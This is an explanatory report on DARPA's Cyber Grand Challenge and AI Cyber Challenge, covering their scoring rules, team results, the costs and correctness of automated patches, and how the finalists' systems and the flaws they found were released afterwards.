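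### Rehearsals and changes after the semifinal

For CGC's rehearsals, DARPA provided one practice opponent for all the teams. It connected to their systems at unannounced times and usually played for about half an hour. Team Shellphish found these sessions very useful for fixing communication errors but too short to test a system under heavy load, and several systems showed signs of overload in the final.

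AIxCC's organisers rehearsed among themselves from January to March 2025, then held three unscored rounds with the finalists, opening on 1 April, 6 May and 5 June. The scored round opened on 26 June. The unscored rounds followed the same rules as the scored one, and the number of challenges and the computing budgets grew from one round to the next. After each unscored round, every team received the data from its own system. Zhang and colleagues say the rehearsals exposed faults on both the organisers' and the teams' sides that would otherwise have caused failures in the final.

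DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) included a procedure for disputes in the middle of a round. The agency could give the teams a list of options and 24 hours to consider it, then let them vote, with its programme manager breaking any tie.

The most important change after the semifinal concerned patches. In the semifinal, a system could submit a patch only for a flaw it had proved itself, so one that was good at repair but poor at discovery had little chance to show it. In the final it could submit a patch without any proof. DARPA also:

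- accepted any crash that it could reproduce, whereas a semifinal proof had to trigger a sanitizer, a tool that watches a running program and raises an alarm when it does something forbidden, such as reading past the end of its memory;
- allowed teams to train their own language models, which it had banned in the semifinal, provided they released the models and let the organisers reproduce them;
- let teams run their systems on cloud computers they set up themselves, in place of a tightly restricted common environment.

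The draft rules that Trail of Bits reviewed in January 2024 gave a small bonus for patches that passed an automatic check of coding style. DARPA removed the bonus in March, before the semifinal, to keep teams focused on finding and repairing flaws.

### The AIxCC scoring formula

A team's total in the final was the sum of its scores on the individual challenges. On each challenge, DARPA added up the points for four kinds of work and multiplied the sum by a measure of accuracy:

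challenge score = accuracy × (proofs + patches + report assessments + bundles).

A system's score was the sum of its points for the four kinds of work. A system that did nothing scored zero, but one could earn points for a patch even if it had not proved a vulnerability.

A proof was worth up to 2 points, a patch up to 6, and a correct verdict on a written report up to 1. DARPA (2025) announced that patches would count three times as much as proofs because repair was the priority. Each value shrank with time, according to the factor

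0.5 + (time remaining) / (2 × total time).

The time multiplier fell from 1 at the start of the challenge to 0.5 at the deadline, so a patch submitted at the last moment still earned 3 points. For a written report, the clock started when the organisers sent it out.

A bundle was a claim that submissions belonged together, for instance that a patch repaired the flaw shown by a particular proof. Correct bundles save maintainers investigation and wrong ones waste their time, so a correct bundle of a proof and a patch earned half their combined value, and a wrong one lost the same amount. Also linking them to a genuine written report was worth another 3 points. With immediate submissions, a full bundle could earn or lose up to 7 points.

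The accuracy multiplier was

1 − (1 − r)⁴,

where r is the share of a team's submissions on that challenge that were accurate. Inputs that failed to cause a crash counted as inaccurate, as did patches that fixed nothing. So did duplicate patches, which would burden a maintainer. Duplicate proofs did no harm to a team's accuracy, because they helped the organisers to test patches. A patch that stopped the crash but failed the functional tests earned nothing but did not count as inaccurate either, since programmers often revise a patch after seeing which tests it fails.

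The organisers tested each patch against every proof of the same flaw, including their own proofs and those from rival teams. Suppose one team's patch makes the photo viewer reject any caption of exactly 5,000 bytes. The patch would stop that team's proof, but a rival's 70-byte caption would still crash the viewer, so the patch would earn nothing. Trail of Bits welcomed the rule in *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup* (2025) because it rewarded patches that removed the underlying cause.

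The rule also gave teams a reason to attack one another's work. Trail of Bits' system looked for proofs that might defeat rivals' patches and submitted them strategically, according to the company's *AIxCC finals*. Unlike the endless loops in CGC, this rivalry helped the organisers, because each extra proof made the test of a patch stricter.

### A worked score

Suppose a system has 12 hours to search a project. It submits a proof after three hours, when three quarters of the time remains. The time factor is 0.5 + 0.75/2 = 0.875, so the proof earns 2 × 0.875 = 1.75 points. It submits a patch after six hours, when the factor is 0.75, and earns 6 × 0.75 = 4.5 points. It then bundles the two correctly, which adds half of their combined 6.25 points, or 3.125. All three submissions are accurate, so the multiplier is 1 and the total is 9.375 points.

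If the patch and the proof are both good but concern different flaws, the bundle is wrong, so the system loses 3.125 points and its sum falls to 3.125. The wrong bundle also counts as an inaccurate submission, so only two of the three submissions are accurate and the multiplier is 1 − (1/3)⁴, or about 0.988. The final score is about 3.09, compared with 6.25 without the bundle. Bundling therefore made sense only if the system was at least slightly more than 50% sure that the patch and the proof matched.

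Finally, return to the correct bundle, but suppose the system also submitted three useless patches. Half of its six submissions are now inaccurate, the multiplier is 1 − (1/2)⁴ = 0.9375, and the score is about 8.79. The three mistakes together cost less than 0.6 points. The penalty grows much faster after that:

| Useless patches alongside the three good submissions | Multiplier | Score |
|---|---|---|
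| 0 | 1 | 9.38 |
| 1 | 0.996 | 9.34 |
| 3 | 0.938 | 8.79 |
| 9 | 0.684 | 6.41 |
| 27 | 0.344 | 3.22 |

A little guessing was therefore worthwhile. A first speculative patch, submitted at half time for some other flaw, would gain 4.5 points if it worked and lose about 0.04 if it didn't, so it was worth trying even with a 1% chance of success. After three failures, the next attempt needed about an 8% chance of success to be worthwhile. Zhang and colleagues explain that the organisers tolerated some errors to let teams experiment, but wanted to deter spam.

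Teams responded to these incentives differently. Based on interviews with the finalists, Trail of Bits reported that, to protect its accuracy, Team Atlanta switched off its ability to submit patches without proofs, while Theori allowed up to two speculative patches for each one backed by a proof. Without its accuracy penalties, Theori would have finished second.

### What a crash can settle

Automatic scoring worked in both contests because a machine can check whether an input crashes a program. The organisers could also check a patch by running the same input again, so they could handle large numbers of results. One AIxCC finalist, Lacrosse, produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw.

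For the written reports, a system only had to say whether each one was correct. Eight of the 13 were, so a system that always answered yes would have been right 62% of the time without reading them. An input that crashes a program is far harder to produce by luck. The report scores were therefore much weaker evidence, and it was sensible to give them the lowest weight.

Even crashes needed some interpretation. One planted flaw crashed its program only on the second run. The organisers ran each proof up to 100 times, but some systems ran theirs only once, got no crash and discarded a valid proof. Counting flaws was harder, because different inputs can trigger the same flaw in different ways. DARPA grouped the proofs after the round, partly by comparing the crashes and partly by using patches the organisers had prepared. Five of the planted flaws were nearly identical errors on different lines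 of one function, and systems that grouped crashes too coarsely counted them as one.

A crash is also a narrow definition of a security problem. Under the rules of the final, a flaw counted only if an input to one of the supplied harnesses could make the program fail. Sanitizers extended this to some flaws that would not ordinarily cause a crash, such as those that let an attacker run commands. But a mistake that showed one patient's records to another would have earned no points if it neither crashed the program nor triggered a sanitizer.

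The largest gap in the scoring was that faulty patches could pass every test. Zhang and colleagues ran two basic AI repair tools on the flaws planted for the final, then had two reviewers examine the patches that passed all the automatic checks. The reviewers rejected 38% of one tool's patches and 46% of the other's. Some patches stopped a program from hanging by limiting how many times a loop could run, without correcting the error that made it endless. Another stopped a crash but made an image library produce the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. The review took two person-weeks of the kind of expert work that automatic scoring was meant to avoid.

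Like CGC, AIxCC calculated its scores by formula, but DARPA knew that machines could not catch everything. It banned patches that merely hid a flaw, such as one that stops a program from releasing the same memory twice by never releasing any memory. It also reserved the right to have people audit submissions for abuses after the round, whereas CGC's designers had ruled out expert judgement entirely.

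The formula also gave every flaw the same value, regardless of how dangerous or hard to find it was. An ordinary fuzzer running under ideal conditions found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. The organisers had deliberately made some of them easy to find, to test repair and the sorting of duplicates. Running costs did not affect the score as long as a team stayed within its budget of hundreds of dollars per challenge, which was more than many volunteer projects could pay.

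A capable system could score low. Several finalists' systems stopped working partway through the final and earned nothing on challenges they might have solved. The organisers had designed the logging to monitor the contest while it ran, so their records were often too incomplete for anyone to tell why a system had missed a particular flaw.

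## What the competing systems found and repaired

### The Cyber Grand Challenge final

Mayhem won the CGC final with 270,042 points. Xandra scored 262,036 and Mechanical Phish 254,452. The other four systems scored between 236,248 and 251,759. Only Mayhem and Xandra beat the 258,500 points that fuzyll calculated a passive system would have scored.

Zurier (2016), in *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest*, reported from Las Vegas that Mayhem won although it broke down more than halfway through. It was taking too long to receive data from the game, and fuzyll found that it did nothing for roughly the last 30 rounds. Mayhem led Xandra by 9,628 points after 48 of the 96 rounds. Xandra outscored it by 1,622 over the second half, but Mayhem still finished 8,006 ahead. For 24 rounds near the end, Mayhem's score matched the passive system's exactly, so the rules that rewarded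 doing nothing so heavily also protected Mayhem's lead when it failed.

The final order also did not match the teams' order on any one skill. *Xandra*, the runner-up team's own paper, reports that its system ranked first at preventing attacks, second at keeping programs available and fourth at proving flaws. Mechanical Phish finished third, although Team Shellphish, which built it, reports that it carried out more successful attacks than any rival. The team later calculated that, with the same tools, it would have come first and won $2 million instead of $750,000 if it had repaired each program only after launching its own attack on it.

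Some individual results were impressive. The organisers had included replicas of famous flaws, including the one exploited by SQL Slammer, a worm that hit 75,000 computers in under ten minutes in 2003. Zurier reported that six of the seven systems repaired that replica and six proved the flaw. Six also repaired a replica of Heartbleed, but only one proved it, so most of those repairs probably came from general hardening of the program and not from identifying the flaw. One system proved a version of a notorious flaw in the mail program Sendmail. According to Communications of the ACM, researchers had published papers on why automatic tools could not find the original.

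*The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (Brumley, 2018) reports that Mayhem found 67% of its flaws by fuzzing and 33% by symbolic execution, which treats a program's input as an unknown and works out which values would make the program follow a particular path. Brumley co-founded the company that built Mayhem. The figures understate the contribution of symbolic execution, because it often reached a promising part of the code where the fuzzer then found the flaw.

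### Mayhem against human teams

The organisers of DEF CON's own capture-the-flag contest invited Mayhem to play against 14 human teams over the following days. Mike Walker, who ran CGC for DARPA, said beforehand that it would be shocking if Mayhem did not finish last.

Mayhem came last, with 72,047 points. The team just above it had 73,368, and the winner, Carnegie Mellon's hacking team PPP, had 113,555. Brumley says that Mayhem was ahead of some human teams on two of the three days. He had an interest in both Mayhem and PPP, since he also advised PPP. He describes one case in which Mayhem did better than PPP. PPP's members suspected that a line of code was vulnerable but could not work out how to attack it, while Mayhem produced a working attack in a fraction of a second.

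### How many planted flaws the AIxCC systems found

The AIxCC counts below combine all the teams, so a flaw counts as found if any one system found it.

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Repaired | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Repaired, as a share of those found | 68% | 80% |
| Average time to a patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |

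Sources report two sets of percentages for the final. Carney's award ceremony slides, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, gave the number of planted flaws as 70, of which the systems found 77% and repaired 61%. DARPA later corrected the number to 63, which raised the figures to 86% and 68%, though the flaws found and repaired were the same.

DARPA said only that the contest's administrator had reviewed the number. A likely explanation is that Carney's slides counted 53 challenges, including five that had no harness and were not scored. Zhang and colleagues left out those five and counted 63 flaws in the other 48. If the other seven flaws were in the unscored challenges, 63 is the fairer denominator, because no team could have earned points for those seven.

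The corrected announcement contains another mistake. It states that teams patched "68% of the vulnerabilities identified", but 68% is the share of all planted flaws that they patched (43 of 63). They patched 80% of the 54 flaws that the systems identified. By coincidence, the systems also patched 68% of the flaws they found in the semifinal (15 of 22), so a reader who took DARPA's sentence literally and compared the two rounds would wrongly conclude that the systems had not improved at repairing what they found.

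The systems very probably improved between the semifinal and the final, but the table can't show by how much, because the final used different projects and flaws. Teams in the final could also submit patches for flaws they had not proved, and the organisers had made some of the flaws easy to find. The clearest sign of progress is in Java. In the semifinal, DARPA credited the systems with 11 patches for C code and only four for Java, but in the final it reported similar success rates in both languages.

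No single system came close to the combined total. Team Atlanta had 43 proofs accepted, including some for flaws that nobody had planted. Trail of Bits (2025) reported finding 28 flaws and repairing 19. A software maintainer who installs one of these systems should expect results like those rather than the combined 86%.

### What $152 paid for

DARPA announced that the teams had spent about $152 per competition task, and contrasted this with bug bounties, the rewards companies pay to people who report flaws, which range from hundreds of dollars to hundreds of thousands. A "task" can't have meant one system's attempt at one challenge, because the teams spent $359,000 in total, which works out to $968 per attempt if seven systems each faced 53 challenges.

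Carney's slides define the $152 figure as the cost of a successful proof, patch, report assessment or bundle. Dividing $359,000 by $152 gives about 2,360 successes, but the submission counts and accuracy rates in Zhang and colleagues' study imply only about 430 accurate submissions once duplicates are removed. Most of the remainder must be duplicates, though this is an inference because DARPA has not published the count. Lacrosse's 1,200 proofs of a single flaw would alone account for about half of DARPA's total.

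The cost looks very different depending on what one divides by:

| What counts as a success | Number | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA's implied count | About 2,360 | $152 |
| Accurate submissions without duplicates | About 430 | About $830 |
| Planted flaws found by at least one system | 54 | About $6,600 |
| Planted flaws repaired by at least one system | 43 | About $8,300 |

The last two rows overstate the cost for someone who wants to run one system, because they include the cost of seven systems searching the same code. Trail of Bits spent $39,600 on its 19 repairs, or about $2,100 each. Theori spent $31,800 and had about 20 patches accepted, or about $1,600 each.

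These figures cover only cloud computing and language model queries during the final. They leave out two years of development, salaries, the prizes and the organisers' own costs. The $359,000 is about 1.2% of the $29.5 million that DARPA offered in prize money. Organisers' costs can also be large. Communications of the ACM put CGC's whole budget at $55 million, nearly four times the estimated $14.25 million that went to its teams.

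Bug bounties are therefore a poor comparison. A bounty has to cover the hunter's time, including searches that find nothing, and companies don't normally pay 1,200 times for the same flaw. An engineer's salary is a fairer comparison. At $200,000 a year, an engineer works about two and a half days for $2,100. That is a good price for finding and repairing a flaw in unfamiliar code, provided the repair is correct.

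### The final scores

Most of what outsiders know about the final beyond DARPA's totals comes from Zhang and colleagues. As insiders, they had access to the systems' code, the contest database, and the organisers' internal reflections and discussions with the teams. Some were at Georgia Tech, and six worked for Kudu Dynamics, which helped to organise the contest. Others came from Texas A&M University and the research company SIFT, whose people entered All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain and Lacrosse respectively. The teams also reviewed the relevant parts of the manuscript before submission. All this gives good reason to expect a favourable account, but much of what the paper reports is unflattering to both organisers and finalists, which makes it easier to believe.

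The category scores below already include the accuracy penalty. The last column gives the share of each team's counted patches that the organisers accepted.

| Team | Proofs | Patches | Reports | Bundles | Total | Points lost to penalty | Patches accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 79.6 | 171.0 | 6.0 | 136.2 | 392.8 | 0.4 | 84% |
| Trail of Bits | 52.4 | 100.9 | 1.0 | 65.1 | 219.4 | 0.6 | 79% |
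| Theori | 54.3 | 101.6 | 4.9 | 49.8 | 210.7 | 16.3 | 32% |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 52.3 | 68.8 | 6.2 | 26.4 | 153.7 | 13.5 | 23% |
| Shellphish | 47.8 | 54.3 | 8.5 | 25.3 | 135.9 | 0.1 | 100% |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.1 | 14.2 | 9.7 | 11.0 | 105.0 | 0.3 | 75% |
| Lacrosse | 1.5 | 4.9 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 1.1 | 33% |

Team Atlanta scored nearly 80% more than the runner-up. It was ahead early, but it built most of its lead after its closest rivals' systems had stopped working. The organisers released the challenges in seven phases. Trail of Bits' system showed no activity after the third, and Theori's showed none after the fourth. Lacrosse ran out of computing resources and crashed. 42-b3yond-6ug had the second-highest score for proofs, but a bug in its patch-submission code left it with almost no points for repairs.

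The Java challenges allow a cleaner comparison because the organisers released nearly all of them in the first two phases, when most systems were still running. Theori scored highest for Java proofs, with 31.6 points to Team Atlanta's 27.0. The comparison is still imperfect because Team Atlanta's system failed on every challenge based on Apache POI, a Java library for office documents. Team Atlanta was still ahead on Java overall, by 122.1 points to 106.3, because of its patches and bundles.

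Team Atlanta, the winner, says it fixed a bug hours before the deadline that could have stopped its system from repairing anything in the final. One line of code prevented the system from patching any file with "fuzz" in its path, in order to protect the testing harnesses. The team then noticed that the organisers had been putting "ossfuzz" in project names, which would have blocked patches to every file in those projects. After fixing the line, the team learned that none of the projects in the final had such a name.

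42-b3yond-6ug did best on the written reports, with 10 of 13 correct, only two more than a system that always answered yes would get. Bundles were more reliable, with 91 of 99 correct. Seven of the eight failures happened because the patch did not work, and one because a system had matched the wrong items.

### How far ordinary tools would have got

A score of 86% means little unless we know how hard the flaws were, so Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary tools on the same 63 planted flaws.

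A standard fuzzer found 34 of the 63 flaws in at least one of three runs, each using 16 processor cores per harness for up to six hours. It found 30 of the 40 flaws in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, partly because the Java programs expected more elaborately structured input.

Two simple AI agents, Anthropic's general-purpose coding tool Claude Code and a minimal patching agent called MultiRetrieval, attempted the repairs. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was already several months old at the time of the final. For each flaw, they received a working proof and the error report, and had three runs at the repair. Claude Code correctly repaired 33 flaws and MultiRetrieval 31, and together they repaired 36 different flaws. Their model queries cost about $340 in total.

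These conditions were much easier than the contest's. The fuzzer ran only on harnesses already known to be able to reach a flaw, while the finalists' systems sometimes had to divide their computers among dozens of harnesses. The agents did not have to find flaws before repairing them. The tools were also not entirely ordinary, because the baseline's fuzzer and MultiRetrieval both came from Team Atlanta's winning system.

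Together, the finalists found 22 flaws that the baseline fuzzer missed, 14 of them in Java, and repaired 16 that neither baseline agent could. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the extra discoveries to language models, because nearly all the systems included ordinary parallel fuzzing. The clearest evidence comes from All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain, which added only language models to its fuzzing and found several flaws that the baseline fuzzer missed. Some of these flaws could be reached only with input compressed or encoded in a particular way, which a model could produce by writing a short script. In 15 of the 22 cases, the systems also had the advantage of knowing which recent change to inspect.

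Yet there were also nine flaws that at least one of the simple agents repaired and none of the seven finalists did. The finalists' failures had mostly mundane causes. Wireshark alone produced 47 harnesses of 455 megabytes each, enough to fill some systems' disks. Another project downloaded its own copy of a testing tool, which bypassed the modified version the systems had installed. In one case, Team Atlanta's system allowed 30 minutes for a repair and spent most of it waiting for Wireshark to compile.

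Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that merely applied the basic techniques reliably would have finished in the top three. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose such a system found the fuzzer's 34 flaws and repaired 19 of them, about the same proportion as the two agents repaired between them. If it submitted everything a quarter of the way through each challenge and bundled every repair correctly, it would earn 59.5 points for proofs, 99.75 for patches and 66.5 for bundles. The total of about 226 points would be enough for second place.

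But nobody entered such a system, and the argument depends heavily on the word "reliably." Each finalist had $2 million and a year to prepare, yet most did not run without a fault for 143 hours on 24 unfamiliar projects.

### Whether the repairs were correct

In the baseline experiment, the automatic checks also passed many patches that human reviewers later rejected. Claude Code produced patches that passed every check for 53 of the 63 flaws (84%), and MultiRetrieval did so for 57 (90%). The reviewers rejected 20 of Claude Code's patches (38%) and 26 of MultiRetrieval's (46%), leaving each agent with accepted repairs for about half of the flaws.

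The rejected patches failed in different ways. Some stopped the crash in one place but left the same error reachable from another. One patch to a program that unpacks archives prevented an attack but also rewrote harmless links between files. Another patch made part of an encoding routine unreachable. In Wireshark, some patches used the length stated in a packet instead of the length the program had already verified. A programmer who knew the project would notice this mistake, but the tests did not cover it.

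Among the finalists, Shellphish had all 11 of its counted patches accepted, perhaps because it fuzzed each patched program for five minutes before submitting the patch. Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits had about four in five accepted, while Theori had 32% and All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain had 23%. Zhang and colleagues trace most of these last two teams' failures to bursts of bad submissions on one or two challenges, probably because the systems generated patches in parallel and did not remove duplicates.

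These acceptance rates are not comparable with the human reviewers' figures. The organisers tested the finalists' patches against every team's proofs, which is stricter than the checks in the baseline experiment but still automatic. DARPA's total of 43 repairs is the number that passed these tests, and some may well contain errors of the kind the reviewers found.

Newer models still have this problem. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports a test of OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on six recently disclosed flaws in software such as Chrome and the Linux kernel. The models produced 6,480 patches, and the researchers discarded 400 where the model seemed to have looked for the official repair. Of the rest, 26% removed the flaw cleanly, 20% removed it but changed the program's behavior in other ways, and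 54% left the flaw in place, introduced a new one, or both. Giving the models accurate information about the flaw and its repair raised the share of clean fixes only to 31%, and giving them wrong information cut it to 15%.

This test was much harder than AIxCC's, so the result does not show that models have got worse since 2025. The researchers chose flaws whose official repairs involved several files, functions or routes through the code, and they deliberately included misleading information in some prompts. After publication, critics suggested that the default settings and cost limits had held the models back, and 1Password added a note acknowledging this.

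The grading is a more serious weakness. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, the full paper behind the test by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, says that the same two models graded the patches and that people examined cases where the models disagreed. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026) objects that, by the paper's own account, its graders missed most of the defects they were supposed to catch. If so, the precise percentages are not very reliable. But graders who miss defects will pass bad patches as clean, so this objection gives no reason to think the models did better than reported.

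Each attempt cost between $2 and $3, including automatic validation. Generating a patch is now so cheap that nearly all the expense is in checking whether it is correct, and the $152 figure also excludes that expense.

### What the ranking measured

Zhang and colleagues describe AIxCC as a test of research, engineering and strategy. Shellphish had the widest range of techniques, spread over 53 components, but its system was so complicated that it missed flaws that basic tools could find. Theori had perhaps the best method of finding flaws, but it lost second place and $1.5 million because it was willing to submit doubtful patches. Team Atlanta built several systems that shared as little as possible, so that one could fail without stopping the others.

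Carney, who ran the contest, said in DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025), a podcast recorded after the final, that the scoreboard accurately reflected how the teams had performed on the day, but not their potential or even their current capability.

Whether this is a defect depends on what the sponsor wants to know. A hospital choosing a tool to protect its software should care about the combination, because an excellent system that stops on the second day is no use to it. A researcher who wants to know which technique finds the most flaws learns much less, because there was only one scored run, the seven systems differed in dozens of ways, and a single bad line of code could have put the winner near the bottom.

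The baseline experiment was far smaller but answers the researcher's question better, because it tested one technique at a time on known flaws, repeated each run three times, and had people check the repairs. Zhang and colleagues recommend that future organisers enter their own simple baseline systems alongside the teams, and design logs that let others work out later why each system succeeded or failed.

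## How the tools were released and who uses them

DARPA wanted software maintainers to use the AIxCC systems after the contest, so it required the finalists to publish them, and all seven did. Half a year later, most of the systems were still hard to run for anyone but the teams that built them, and those teams have done nearly all the documented bug-hunting since. After CGC, by contrast, DARPA published the contest materials but let self-funded teams keep their systems private.

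### What the AIxCC teams and organisers released

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), part of the Linux Foundation, advised DARPA on the contest. Shortly after the semifinal, OpenSSF's David Wheeler explained the release condition in a mailing-list message, which is reproduced in Ortega's *Re* (2024). To accept prize money or enter the final, a team had to release its tools by the following year under a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative. Such licences let anyone use, change and redistribute the software, even in a commercial product.

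The release condition applied to the semifinal prizes, so it bound all seven finalists, including the four that won nothing in the final. If DARPA had attached it only to the final prizes, it could have required just three teams to release their systems.

On the day of the awards, DARPA promised the contest data "in the coming weeks". AIxCC's slides at the ceremony listed October as the release date.

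| Material | Planned release | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Systems by Shellphish, Team Atlanta, Theori and Trail of Bits | 8 August 2025 | Released that day |
| SHERPA, a tool that writes fuzzing harnesses | 8 August 2025 | Released that day |
| System by All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 10 August 2025 | Released |
| Systems by 42-b3yond-6ug and Lacrosse | 24 August 2025 | Released |
| Contest infrastructure and challenges | October 2025 | Challenge code still pending in February 2026, since added to the archive |
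| Telemetry (the systems' activity logs) | October 2025 | Not listed by name in the archive |

AIxCC's *Open Source Archive* now also offers the program that calculated the final scores and a benchmark called CRUMBS.

The organisers had good reason to hold back some of the data, because the final had found real flaws in widely used software. Publishing the challenges and logs could have shown attackers where to look before the maintainers had fixed those flaws. According to the slides, the October release depended on telling the maintainers first. In February 2026, Zhang and colleagues still described the contest database as awaiting release. For at least six months, outsiders could read the systems' code but could not check the results.

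### What lasted from CGC

MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Grand Challenge* (CGC) archive holds the programs, the teams' submissions and the scores from both the qualifier and the final, along with the tools needed to run a similar event. All of it is free for research. AIxCC's organisers have not yet released comparable data, but they face a disclosure problem that CGC did not, because the flaws in CGC were in programs that nobody used.

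The Cyber Grand Challenge programs proved useful for research because their flaws are known. They originally ran only on DARPA's DECREE operating system, but Trail of Bits later adapted many of them to ordinary operating systems, and they became a common test for fuzzers.

The teams took different routes with their systems. ForAllSecure, which was founded in 2012, two years before CGC opened, kept Mayhem as a commercial product. After the win, co-founder David Brumley told Carnegie Mellon University that the prize money would help bring the technology to consumers and protect devices such as smartphones and thermostats. The military became a more important customer. In 2020 ForAllSecure announced a Defense Department contract worth up to $45 million to spread Mayhem across the armed forces.

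Shellphish published Mechanical Phish voluntarily. The system relied on angr, an open-source toolkit for analysing binaries that the team's members helped create. Few people would want to run Mechanical Phish today, since it was written for DECREE, but angr remains in use. Zhang and colleagues cite the paper that introduced angr when they describe the program-analysis methods of the AIxCC finalists.

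CGC also gave people experience building such systems. Tyler Nighswander, who was on the winning Mayhem team in 2016, now works at the AIxCC finalist Theori. Lacrosse's AIxCC system drew on FuzzBomb, which some of the same researchers had built for CGC. These links may have mattered as much as the code, though they are easy to overlook because no licence or archive records them.

### How many real flaws the AIxCC final uncovered

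The final's planted flaws tested the systems, but only the zero-days could make anyone's software safer. There are three published counts.

| Source | Zero-days | By language | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA, August 2025 | 18 | 6 in C, 12 in Java | Flaws announced on the day of the awards |
| Zhang and colleagues, February 2026 | 25 | 10 in C, 15 in Java | Distinct flaws in the contest data, listed one by one |
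| Woeste, 2026 | 27 | Not given | Candidate issues that outside engineers reproduced |

Nobody has published an explanation of why the counts differ. The first number was probably preliminary, because DARPA announced it before outside engineers had finished checking the findings. The gap between 25 and 27 could come from how each group separated related crashes, or from a few real flaws that the organisers found while preparing the challenges and used alongside the planted ones. The best figure for distinct flaws is 25, because Zhang and colleagues identify each flaw and the project it belongs to.

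Most of the 25 flaws were not very alarming. Only two of the ten in C were recorded as buffer overflows, the kind of error in the photo viewer example. Four were arithmetic overflows, in which a calculation produces a number too large for the space reserved. Most of the Java flaws made a program run out of memory or stack space, which can crash a service but does not by itself let an attacker take it over. More than half of the 25 were in two Java document libraries, nine in PDFBox and four in Apache POI.

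The systems also produced patches for some of these flaws. DARPA counted 11 patches in August 2025, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 12.

### Why some findings did not count as security bugs

OpenSSF brought in the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), a non-profit, to handle the reports. OSTIF chose Ada Logics, a security firm with long experience of fuzzing open-source software. Its engineers had to reproduce each crash before anyone contacted a maintainer. Woeste, of OSTIF, reports that the engineers eventually reproduced all 27 candidates. In several cases they sent the maintainers both the report and a patch written by one of the competing systems.

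A crash that engineers can reproduce may still not be a security problem. Each project has a threat model, meaning a view of which attacks its software should withstand. In its threat model, the Apache POI project warns users to expect any type of exception (an error that interrupts a program) when they process documents. A system that made POI throw an exception could still earn points under the contest's rules.

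Other findings were real but no longer new. The maintainers had changed some of the code between the final and the checks, and OSS-Fuzz had already found one bug, which the project had not fixed. Woeste thinks the contest probably caused some of the early fixes. The AIxCC teams had given their fuzzing harnesses to the projects before the engineers finished checking, and the harnesses found the same bugs.

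Woeste does not say how many of the findings maintainers accepted as security problems, but names six affected projects: curl, shadowsocks-libev, healthcare-data-harmonization, hertzbeat, little-cms and mongoose. Zhang and colleagues place only 10 of their 25 flaws in those six projects and the other 15 in PDFBox, POI, systemd and Wireshark. If Woeste named only the projects with something left to report, the number of security problems could be closer to 10 than to 25. This is a guess, but it would explain why POI is missing from Woeste's list.

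Woeste suggests that future systems should read a project's documentation before reporting anything, to learn what the project considers a security bug. This would be harder than the task DARPA set, because a threat model often depends on judgement and many projects have never written one down.

According to Wheeler, Team Atlanta's system found a real bug in the database SQLite3 during the semifinal, and SQLite3's developers fixed it within days.

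### A second prize for real repairs

After the contest, DARPA and ARPA-H offered the finalists another $1.4 million for using their systems on important real software. The fullest account comes from Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication. Teams proposed projects to examine, and DARPA reviewed the proposals and followed how the teams dealt with the projects' maintainers. DARPA capped the winnings at $200,000 per team and $10,000 per project.

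By the time this prize closed in March 2026, the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux, SQLite and Redis. DARPA had paid out $830,000, or 59% of the money on offer.

These figures don't fit the stated terms well. If DARPA paid $10,000 only once per project, the total for thirty-odd projects would have been little more than $300,000. The actual total is exactly $10,000 for each of the 83 flaws, so DARPA may have paid per flaw, or the limit may have applied to each team separately, with several teams earning money from the same projects.

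Either way, the average payment was $10,000 per flaw. DARPA had presented the contest as cheaper than bug bounties, but now it was paying an ordinary bounty price. It was also buying something more valuable, because the teams had to work on software that people use and deal with its maintainers, neither of which the contest's scoring formula had rewarded.

Even skilled teams with working systems left $570,000 of the available money unclaimed. They may have had better uses for their time or found it slow to get flaws confirmed and fixed.

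### Why outsiders could not run the systems

Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *OSS-CRS*, examined the code of all seven released systems and concluded that they remained largely unusable outside their original teams. They identified three causes:

- **Dependence on the contest's cloud.** The teams had written their systems for Microsoft's Azure cloud, in an environment that the organisers shut down after the final. Team Atlanta's winning system, Atlantis, needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 tebibytes of storage.
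- **Duplicated work.** Each team had built its own tools for tracking spending, testing patches and switching between language models. Each would now have to keep those tools up to date as the model and cloud companies changed their services.
- **Systems that do not come apart.** A researcher who wanted to combine one team's fuzzer with another's patching agent would have to rewrite one of them.

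The conclusion was a little too strong. Chin and colleagues' own comparison shows that Trail of Bits, Theori and All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain had released versions that could run on a single machine, and that Shellphish had published instructions for running its system on one. Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) changed "all seven" to "the majority" in the version of the paper they presented in August. The researchers were offering a solution to the problem they described, but most of them come from Team Atlanta's university, and their harshest example is Team Atlanta's own system.

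OSS-CRS is a common platform for running these systems on an ordinary computer. A user writes one configuration file that lists the software to examine, the systems to run, and the processor cores, memory and money each system may use. The platform then prepares the systems, compiles the software and starts the search. All language model requests pass through a single gateway, which blocks any that would exceed the budget. Without spending limits, a system can cost more than $1,000 an hour. Systems running together can share their findings, so one team's patching agent can work on a crash found by another team's fuzzer.

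OSS-CRS accepts any project already set up for OSS-Fuzz, which gives it more than 1,000 possible targets. By August 2026, Chin and colleagues had moved parts of every finalist's system onto OSS-CRS.

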